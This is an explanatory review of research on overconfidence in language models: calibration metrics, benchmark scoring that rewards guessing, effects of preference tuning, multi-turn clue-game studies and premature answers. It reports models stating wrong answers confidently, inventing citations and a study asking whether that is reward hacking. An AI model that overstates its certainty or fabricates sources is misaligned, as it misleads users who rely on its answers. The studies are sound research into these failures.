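# Overconfidence in language model answers across conversations and retrieved documents

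## Confidence, calibration and uncertain premises

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, and repeating. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer questions. They are overconfident when they state answers with more certainty than their accuracy supports. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, as Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues recount in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). It used a hedge (a phrase such as "it's possible" that marks a statement as uncertain) in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

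Before each reply, a chat model reads all the earlier messages and replies as one long text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software also adds passages from a document collection or the web to that text. Markers separate the user's words from the model's own, but they don't give the probability that any of it is true. A user's hunch, a mistake in an earlier reply and a sentence from a good encyclopedia all appear as plain text, and the model can only infer from wording and context how far to rely on each.

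Confidence is an estimate, expressed in words or as a number from 0 to 1, of how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers either take it from the model's internal probabilities or ask the model to state it, which gives verbalized confidence. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. It is calibrated if 80 answers are right and overconfident by 25 percentage points if only 55 are.

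A single answer rarely shows whether a model is overconfident. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) describes a model that assigned 93% confidence to the answer that Geoffrey Hinton received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, when the recipient was Michio Sugeno. But a perfectly calibrated model is also wrong on 7 of every 100 answers it gives at 93% confidence, so diagnosing overconfidence requires many such answers. Calibration is also not the same as knowledge. A model that gets half its answers right and assigns 50% confidence to every one is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

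### What an uncertain premise should do to a conclusion

Many answers rest on something that is itself in doubt. A user asks how long the flight to Portland takes, and the model assumes Portland, Oregon, rather than Portland, Maine. Call that assumption A, and let C be the claim that the flight time in the reply is right. Say that A has probability 0.6, and that C has probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false (the figure might happen to fit the other city). The probability of C is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each one is:

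P(C) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58

A model that treats A as certain reports 0.9 confidence in C, which is 32 percentage points too high. Its reasoning from A to C is correct, and the whole error comes from ignoring the uncertainty about A.

The overstatement equals the probability that A is false times the difference A makes to the probability of C, which here is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.32. Taking A for granted therefore does little harm if A is nearly certain or if C would hold anyway. A careful answer needs to hedge only the assumptions that are both doubtful and important to its conclusion.

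Uncertainty also compounds across the steps of an answer. Suppose an answer needs three steps, each with a 0.8 chance of being right if the earlier ones are, and fails if any step fails. Its probability of being right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, but a model that treats each finished step as fact and considers only the last one reports 0.8. With ten such steps, the true probability is about 0.11, and the model would still report 0.8. In real chains, a wrong step sometimes leads to a right answer by luck, in which case 0.512 is a lower bound for the three-step answer.

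New evidence can justify raising the probability of a premise. If the user later mentions the Oregon coast, the 0.6 probability for "Portland, Oregon" should rise. Repetition should not raise it, because a guess restated in the model's fourth reply has no better grounds than it had in the first. But once the conversation history states "Portland, Oregon" as fact, the text the model reads next does not include the 0.6.

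### Overconfidence on single questions

Models lose track of doubt partly because their initial confidence estimates are mostly unsound, even for complete, standalone questions. Chhikara asked nine models to answer three sets of factual questions and state their confidence in each answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions chosen to be hard, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 35% right with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence) of 0.45. On the easier TriviaQA, it got 90% right with an ECE of 0.07. Small Llama models got about 5% right on SimpleQA, with an ECE near 0.8. Stated confidence falls much more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder.

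Those models are old by now. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (February 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how the test would score errors and abstentions (replies that decline to answer, or ask for what is missing, instead of guessing). When a wrong answer lost the equivalent of 3 or 9 points and a right one gained 1, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

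### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, gives the best-known explanation. It has two parts, one for each stage of training.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen or has seen only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones, minus some correction terms that are often small. For patternless facts, the result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the data contain no errors.

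Such a model need not be overconfident, though. Pretraining penalizes a model more when it gave less probability to the text that came next. If its probabilities for some broad class of statements were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the excess. When asked for an unknown birthday, a pretrained model will give a date that is probably wrong, but it will have spread its probability across many dates, so the low probability it gave that date reflects how likely it is to be wrong.

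The second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant, which developers evaluate with tests. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this scoring, even a poor guess is better than abstaining, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

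Results from two small OpenAI models illustrate how this affects a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, first without stating a scoring rule in the question and then with an instruction to make their best guess because only right answers earn credit. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
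|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

With no rule stated, o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it answers more than three-quarters of questions wrong. Newer systems show similar reversals. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 230 financial requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first when graders scored only whether a response did the task. It dropped to fourth when responses also lost points for claims refuted by outside sources, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first and GPT-6 Astra gained three places.

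Right-or-wrong scoring only partly explains overconfidence. It gives a model no reason to abstain or state its uncertainty, but it also gives no reason to sound certain. A model could guess at every question and still be perfectly calibrated if it labeled each guess "20% sure" and was right 20% of the time. The claim that leaderboards shape model behavior also depends on an inference about how companies choose data, methods and models, which no experiment directly supports. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

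The argument does predict that models will guess without signalling uncertainty, and Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found plenty of this in *Wrong with Confidence*. They gave five open models, the smallest with 27 billion parameters, 142 factual questions in a complete form and in a form without the key referent ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. This fits the incentive account but doesn't test it, because the study varied the questions and not the training.

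### What tuning on human preferences adds

Human raters may push language models toward sounding certain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training steers the chat model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns to predict that preference.

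The classic evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. They show that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but no longer did after reinforcement learning. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the pretrained version of Llama 2 was well calibrated, while the answers of the RLHF-tuned chat version shifted more when the researchers reworded a question.

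*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It tested base and tuned versions of six open models, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.06 for the base versions and 0.19 for the tuned ones. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate user from assistant, raised it to 0.22. Accuracy rose by nearly five points over the two steps, even though calibration worsened. The increase in error varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. The tuned versions were also worse calibrated than the base ones when asked to state their confidence.

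This comparison does not show on its own that training on human preferences causes overconfidence. A tuned release has usually been through supervised training on example answers as well as preference tuning, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the combined effect. Other rewards also seem to make overconfidence worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the reward depends on correctness and not on human preferences. Confidence rose during training and overconfidence got worse. This result is consistent with the scoring argument, because such a reward resembles a right-or-wrong test applied during training.

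Some evidence points the other way. In Chhikara's study, the large GPT-4 models, which had gone through RLHF, were among the best calibrated of the nine models. But they were also the most accurate, and the study included no untuned versions for comparison, so it does not show whether tuning helped or hurt calibration. The comparisons of models before and after tuning deserve more weight. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests those results arise because training improves what developers measure, and they seldom measure calibration.

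### What critics answer

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account outright and attribute the problem to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer must always produce a next token and has no part that withholds an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern of text is, not whether a claim is true. They argue that rewarding "I don't know" would therefore teach a model the phrase without teaching it when the phrase applies. Their remedy is an external checker that tests each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the answer if the claim fails.

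The two camps agree on more than the title suggests, since Kalai and colleagues also hold that pretraining by itself produces errors. They disagree about whether a model can tell when to abstain, and the figures for GPT-5-mini bear on that question. Told to guess, it got 21.8% of the questions right. With no rule stated, it attempted only 36.8% of them. Had it picked those at random, it would have got about 8% of all questions right, but it got 16.0%, so its abstentions fell mainly on questions it would have missed. Abstention can work whether or not the signal behind it counts as knowledge, though that is a fair philosophical question. The critics do have a point about reliability, since more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini chose to give were still wrong.

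*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests whether reward during training causes models to invent citations. Naboulsi registered his predictions in advance, then put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. He had predicted that if reward were the cause, the rise would be steepest where invention is most tempting, but that pattern did not appear. Obedience could also explain the rise, because a tuned model supplies sources when asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that reward is "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause, and proof would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

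## How confidence is measured turn by turn

Researchers measuring a model's confidence at each turn of a conversation must choose how to read it and how to score it against the answers. Both choices change the result, so a figure for overconfidence means little without the method used to get it. Zhaohan Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, put TriviaQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. On its first answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 when they took confidence from the model's token probabilities and 0.22 when they asked the model to state it. With Qwen2.5 7B, a similar model from Alibaba, the error was 0.24 using token probabilities and 0.15 using agreement among repeated samples.

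### Ways to read confidence from a model

Length-normalized likelihood uses the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

confidence = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

Length-normalized likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a total probability of 0.36 and a length-normalized likelihood of 0.71. Without normalization, long answers would nearly always get low scores. But the score measures how predictable the wording is, so a model that splits its probability between "NYC" and "New York City" gets a low score even if it reliably names the right city.

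Retrieved documents instead raise likelihood. Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, studied five open models that search for documents and read them before answering. They looked most closely at Tongyi-DeepResearch, which took 93% of its content words from the retrieved text in a typical run. Tokens that also appeared in that text had probabilities about 1.6 times as high as other tokens, whether or not the documents answered the question. When the researchers removed the documents, the log-probabilities of the copied tokens fell about twice as far as those of the others, so the documents at least partly caused the difference. Confidence pooled over a whole run stayed at 87% of its peak on questions that every run got wrong. Even so, a randomly chosen right run had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time.

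Verbalized confidence is simpler to obtain. The researcher shows the model its own answer and asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, sometimes telling it to reason first.

Self-consistency estimates confidence by asking the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and taking the share of replies that match the answer. If 14 of 20 replies name the same city, confidence is 0.7. That share measures how stable an answer is, so a model with a firm misconception scores close to 1.

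To measure P(True), the researcher shows the model its answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the letter A as its next token.

P(Sufficient) works the same way, but the prompt asks whether the information so far is enough to conclude that the answer is exactly the one proposed. Option B, the negative answer, covers cases where the information is too limited, leaves other answers possible or contradicts the proposed one. Caiqi Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* for conversations in which information arrives piece by piece.

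| Method | Access it needs | Extra cost at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized likelihood | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None |
| Verbalized confidence | Text replies | One short reply, longer with reasoning |
| Self-consistency | Text replies | Many more answers, often 10 to 20 |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the next token | One more reading of the conversation |
| P(Sufficient) | Probabilities of the next token | One more reading of the conversation |

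Sampling takes a lot of computation. *LoVeC* (2026), which trains models to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer, reports that its method is 20 times as fast as self-consistency.

Access to token probabilities is the harder limit with commercial models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists the request for token probabilities as ignored. On OpenAI's developer forum, a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them with reasoning switched off. Where token probabilities are missing, researchers can ask the A-or-B question many times and count the letters, but this loses the efficiency that makes P(True) attractive.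 Limited access is one reason so much of the evidence comes from open models.

### Scoring a single turn

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 0.8 confidence in each answer, and 78 are right. After a second message from the user, it answers all 100 again, still with 0.8 confidence, and 55 are right.

Written as a formula, ECE weights each group's gap between accuracy and average confidence by the group's share of all N answers:

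ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here the answers at each turn form a single group, so ECE is 0.02 at turn 1 and 0.25 at turn 2. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues call ECE at a fixed turn ECE@T. They used it to show that persuasive user messages damage calibration. Pooling the turns gives 133 right answers out of 200 and an ECE of 0.135, which doesn't show that nearly all the error arose at turn 2.

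The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. With 80% confidence in every answer and accuracy of 78% at turn 1 and 55% at turn 2, the score is 0.78 × 0.2² + 0.22 × 0.8² = 0.172 at turn 1 and 0.55 × 0.2² + 0.45 × 0.8² = 0.310 at turn 2.

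AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

Mean confidence on wrong answers is what its name suggests:

mean confidence on wrong answers = (sum of c over wrong answers) / (number of wrong answers)

| Score | Turn 1 (78 right) | Turn 2 (55 right) |
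|---|---|---|
| ECE@T | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.172 | 0.310 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Half of these scores do not reflect the change. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and here they are all equal. It would also stay the same if the model halved every confidence it gave. Mean confidence on wrong answers stays at 0.8 even though the number of wrong answers has doubled.

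ECE has the opposite weakness, since it can be zero even when confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both kinds of failure, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. If the model had reported 0.55 confidence for every answer at turn 2, it would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.2475, worse than the 0.172 it scored at turn 1, when it was slightly overconfident. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare across turns or models with different accuracy.

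A model's average confidence in its wrong answers is useful mainly for comparing settings. A high average does not by itself show overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model is confident in some wrong answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this average in *The Confidence Dichotomy* to compare models with and without search and code tools. They counted only questions that the model got wrong in every setting, because otherwise the average for a more accurate setting would have covered a different, probably harder, set of questions.

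ECE is also unreliable in small samples. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 answers has a standard deviation of 0.04, so chance could easily explain the 0.02 gap at turn 1 but not the 0.25 gap at turn 2. When a group contains only one answer, given at 0.8 confidence, the gap is 0.2 if the answer is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of 0.32.

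Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested three commercial models over five turns, with only 15 questions per model in each multi-turn test. In a control condition, he asked the same questions repeatedly in fresh conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.327 on the first asking to 0.005 on the second. An accident of sampling or grading is a better explanation for this drop than the "natural improvement" he describes, because nothing carries over from one fresh conversation to the next. GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.355 to 0.629 over five turns of one conversation, but that result comes from an equally small sample.

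### Scoring a whole conversation

Conversations differ in length, so the third turn may come near the end of one and near the start of another. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues place turn i of a conversation with L turns at information level i/L. They divide the levels into B bands and average the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bands:

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the example, turn 1 is at level 0.5 and turn 2 is at level 1. If each level has its own band, InfoECE is (0.02 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.135.

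InfoECE is a weaker test of calibration than ordinary ECE because it averages confidence over all the answers in a band before measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose half the answers in a band have 0.9 confidence and are all wrong, and the other half have 0.1 confidence and are all right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so InfoECE is zero, even though ordinary ECE is 0.9 and AUROC is 0, the worst possible score. A low InfoECE therefore doesn't prove good calibration. A high one does prove poor calibration, because the gap in a band can never exceed the ordinary ECE of the answers in it.

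Kendall's tau measures whether confidence rises as the conversation goes on. It takes every pair of turns and counts those in which the later turn has higher confidence (rising) and those in which it has lower confidence (falling):

τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / (all pairs)

Confidences of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 over four turns make six pairs, five rising and one falling, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In the two-turn example, confidence stays at 0.8, so τ is 0. Because τ depends only on order, confidences of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 get the same perfect score of 1 as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

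Confidence should sometimes fall as clues arrive, so a perfect τ is not quite the right goal. Suppose the leading candidate has a probability of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each. A clue that eliminates the leader leaves four candidates at 0.25 each, so confidence in the best guess should drop from 0.6 to 0.25. New evidence never lowers the probability of the best guess when averaged over all the clues that might arrive, but it can in a particular conversation.

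### The clue games

Caiqi Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized confidence with and without reasoning, self-consistency, P(True) and P(Sufficient) on dialogues in which every turn adds useful information. To create them, they had one language model hold a secret answer and give a clue at each turn, while another guessed and judged whether other answers were still possible. A dialogue ended when the guesser was right and ruled out other answers, and the researchers discarded dialogues that never reached that point. This left 226 games of Twenty Questions about objects and 223 games about cities, with seven or eight turns each on average. In one city game, the first four clues were that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The answer was Bogor, in Indonesia, but many other cities fit those clues.

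The researchers then gave the same fixed dialogues to Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B). At each turn, the model guessed the answer, and the researchers measured its confidence in that guess. They also used two sets of quiz questions, GRACE and TrickMe. Each question has a single answer from the start and moves from obscure clues to easy ones.

The table gives InfoECE followed by τ for the two games. "Stated" is verbalized confidence without reasoning.

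| Game and model | Accuracy | Stated | Self-consistency | P(True) | P(Sufficient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Llama 8B | 25% | 0.68 / −0.06 | 0.18 / 0.37 | 0.69 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.39 |
| Objects, Llama 70B | 34% | 0.60 / 0.18 | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.68 / 0.41 | 0.13 / 0.48 |
| Objects, Qwen 7B | 25% | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.45 / 0.14 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.37 / 0.55 |
| Objects, Qwen 72B | 32% | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.67 |
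| Cities, Llama 8B | 15% | 0.75 / −0.07 | 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.67 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.69 |
| Cities, Llama 70B | 19% | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.57 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.82 |
| Cities, Qwen 7B | 13% | 0.49 / 0.27 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.51 |
| Cities, Qwen 72B | 16% | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.13 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.84 |

Most of these numbers are poor because the models had to guess before the clues had ruled out enough answers. They were usually wrong, and most methods gave confidence far above accuracy. P(Sufficient) had the lowest InfoECE in six of the eight rows, including all four for cities. The two exceptions were for objects, where self-consistency did much better for Llama 8B and P(True) did slightly better for Qwen 72B. P(Sufficient) had less of an advantage on the quiz questions, where it had the lowest error in three of eight cases and self-consistency had the lowest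 in four.

Confidence often rose across turns without being well calibrated. When Qwen 72B reasoned before stating its confidence in the city game, its confidence started much too high and then rose, so τ was 0.79, almost as high as for P(Sufficient), but InfoECE was 0.65.

The researchers also measured confidence in the correct answer at each turn, whatever the model had guessed. This usually raised τ, for example from 0.09 to 0.60 for self-consistency with Llama 8B on cities, perhaps partly because a model's guess changes between turns, so the ordinary τ compares confidence in different answers. There were exceptions, such as Llama 70B's stated confidence on cities, where τ fell from 0.17 to −0.11. Nobody can use this version in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

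### Turns that add length but no information

Confidence might rise just because the conversation gets longer. To test this, Caiqi Zhang and colleagues replaced a real clue with a placebo, an exchange that is true but useless, such as establishing that the city has roads or that the object "is what it is". They compared confidence before the turn, after the placebo and after the real clue. Across 40 combinations of model, game and method, real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 and placebos did so in 18. If placebos had no effect, chance would produce about 2 significant changes.

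P(True) was especially vulnerable to placebos in the city game. With Llama 8B, it rose by 12 percentage points after a placebo and by 10 after a real clue. With Qwen 72B, it rose by 15 points after a placebo and by 29 after a real clue. Stated confidence was erratic. For example, Qwen 7B's fell by 9 points after a real clue.

The results for P(Sufficient), in percent, were better but uneven:

| Game and model | Before | After placebo | After real clue |
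|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Llama 8B | 52 | 49 | 67 |
| Objects, Llama 70B | 20 | 15 | 33 |
| Objects, Qwen 7B | 47 | 39 | 68 |
| Objects, Qwen 72B | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| Cities, Llama 8B | 44 | 46 | 54 |
| Cities, Llama 70B | 14 | 3 | 28 |
| Cities, Qwen 7B | 41 | 20 | 46 |
| Cities, Qwen 72B | 65 | 53 | 52 |

In seven of the eight rows, confidence was higher after the real clue than after the placebo. A useless turn doesn't weaken the support from earlier clues, so confidence should stay the same. Qwen 7B's fall from 41% to 20% after a placebo is therefore an error, though the researchers count such drops in the method's favor, as a penalty for useless turns. Real conversations contain many turns that add nothing, and each could make a well-supported answer look unsupported.

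The last row is the clearest case against P(Sufficient). Qwen 72B's confidence fell 13 points after a real clue about the city and 12 after a placebo, so the method did not distinguish between them. The real clue brought confidence closer to the model's accuracy, but the placebo did so nearly as well. The result is also hard to reconcile with the τ of 0.84 for the same model, game and method, which means confidence was higher at the later turn in more than 80% of pairs. Perhaps the turns chosen for the placebo test were unusual. A copying error is also possible, because the value after the real clue, 51.98, is also the starting value for P(True) in the same game.

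### The same clues as a summary

In another test, the researchers condensed the clues so far into a sentence or two and presented them in a single message. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, but confidence often changed substantially. In the object game, P(Sufficient) fell from 63% to 13% for Qwen 7B and from 35% to 15% for Llama 70B. Llama 70B's stated confidence about cities rose from 81% to 88%. The summaries were meant to keep all the essential information, so a sound measure of the evidence should have stayed about the same.

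Caiqi Zhang and colleagues conclude that summaries make P(Sufficient) worse calibrated in small models and better calibrated in large ones, but they appear to have swapped the labels of the two Llama models in this comparison. For example, they report that InfoECE in the object game fell from 0.40 to 0.10 for Llama 70B, although their main results before any summary list 0.13 for Llama 70B and 0.41 for Llama 8B. Llama 70B's average confidence also matched its accuracy of about 34% before the summary and was far below it afterward, so its calibration should have got worse.

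With the labels switched back, model size no longer explains the pattern. Summaries improved calibration for Llama 8B in both games and for Qwen 72B on cities, where P(Sufficient) had been much too high. They worsened calibration for Llama 70B, where P(Sufficient) had been about right. A general decrease in P(Sufficient) would produce both effects.

### Is sufficient evidence the same as a correct answer?

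P(Sufficient) estimates the probability that the clues settle the answer, and P(True) the probability that the guess is right, but the clue-game study scored both against whether the guess was correct. Suppose the clues settle the answer in 30% of conversations, and the model always answers those correctly. In the other 70%, it guesses correctly 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. A perfect P(Sufficient) would be 1 in the settled conversations and 0 in the others, averaging 0.30. InfoECE would record the difference of 0.14 as error, even though every judgment of sufficiency was correct.

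The two targets nearly coincide when guesses made too early are almost always wrong. That was largely true of the city game, which may be why P(Sufficient) did best there. The targets differ when the model already knows what the conversation leaves out. For example, a passage about Brazil doesn't give a model enough information to name the capital of France, but the model will very likely answer correctly anyway. This would also help explain why P(Sufficient) had a smaller advantage on quiz questions, where a model may recognize the answer from an early clue that doesn't strictly prove it.

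A model can also answer incorrectly when it has sufficient evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, asked Qwen3.5 9B when the party that Alaska generally supports took control of the Senate. The model was given all three paragraphs needed to work out the date, but it was right in 2 of 10 attempts.

Li and colleagues therefore define evidence as sufficient to the degree that the model, drawing on what it already knows, answers correctly from it. They estimate this by sampling ten answers. The same evidence can be enough for one model and too little for another. They also measure confidence before the model answers, by asking it to choose between A (answer now) and S (seek more information) and reading the probability of A. This suits a system that must decide whether to answer or ask a question. Someone who has to justify a conclusion, such as a doctor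 ordering surgery, needs sufficiency in the stricter sense, because a lucky guess doesn't justify one.

The researchers tested newer models (Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, Qwen3.8 27B and Kimi K2.6) and found a weakness that placebo turns can't detect. One set of questions required three facts in sequence. To find out who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion, a model must identify Islam, then Ali, then Abu Musa Ashaari. When models were given the first two supporting paragraphs but not the third, confidence without training averaged 0.71, while the success rate was 0.06. Relevant evidence raised confidence even when it wasn't enough to answer the question. Length doesn't explain this, because the researchers added irrelevant paragraphs so that the model always saw three.

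With the same prompt, Qwen3.5 9B was overconfident on all three test sets, while Qwen3.8 27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. A single correction for all models, such as subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure, would therefore improve calibration for some and worsen it for others.

Li and colleagues also prove that good calibration is not enough when evidence changes. They split the mean squared error of confidence into two parts, one for errors in a question's average confidence and one for errors in how confidence moves as the evidence changes. For example, a model's chance of success on a question might be 0.1 at each of the first three stages and 0.9 once the decisive fact arrives, for an average of 0.3. A model that reports 0.3 at every stage has no error in the average, and if it reports the average chance of success in this way for every question, it is perfectly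 calibrated. But its mean squared error on this question is 0.12, all of it from ignoring the evidence, and its confidence does not indicate when to stop asking questions and answer.

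## Answering before the necessary information has arrived

A premature answer is one that a model gives before it has the information needed to support it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives an example from a conversation with Qwen3.5 9B. The user wants to know how much Maria raises by baking 6 trays of 12 muffins, donating a quarter of them and selling the rest at $2 each, but reveals these facts a piece at a time. At the third turn, before the donation has come up, the model answers $144, the price of all 72 muffins. After the user mentions the donation, the model revises its answer to the correct $108.

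The arithmetic in the first answer is correct. But the model needed to know how many muffins Maria sold, and the conversation did not include that number, so the model calculated as if she had sold them all. A reader can't tell from the $144 figure whether that assumption came from the user or the model.

Such gaps are hard to detect because nothing in the text marks them. A problem that mentions trays, muffins and a price already looks complete. The researchers had attached a detector that uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that information is missing, and prompts the model to ask for clarification when the estimate reaches 0.5. At the third turn the estimate was 0.35, so the detector didn't prompt the model to ask.

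*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates high confidence in a wrong diagnosis from a failure to recognize that asking or abstaining would be better. A model with low confidence may also answer too soon because its training favors responsiveness. Only high confidence in a wrong diagnosis is overconfidence in the usual sense, but the user cannot tell the two apart if the reply contains no hedge.

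Models can often tell that information is missing when asked. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash logic problems with up to four facts missing and asked how many more they needed. The models answered "none" for only 0.6% of the problems. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. In conversations where they could ask for one fact per turn, they often stopped before they had enough to determine the answer. They solved the same problems when they had all the facts, so weak reasoning does not explain the failures.

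Ordinary users don't ask a model whether their question is complete, and without special instructions a model may rarely check. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B without such instructions asked for clarification on 1.6% of one set of vague requests and 2.0% of another. Two human annotators chose to ask on at least 96% of a sample from the first set and on all of a sample from the second. The annotators had an advantage, since they saw the complete request next to the vague one and only had to judge whether the missing details mattered. That probably explains some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

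### Questions without their subject

Sadi and colleagues gave five open models two versions of each question, one complete and one without its subject, and also measured how the omission affected the answers. Both versions had the same correct answer, and each received 710 replies.

| Reply | Complete question | Subject missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

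When the subject was missing from a question, the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The number of wrong replies did not rise, because the models asked for clarification or declined to answer a third of the time. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, 97 answers went from right to wrong when the subject was missing, and 20 went from wrong to right. Differences in which questions the models attempted therefore don't explain the higher error rate.

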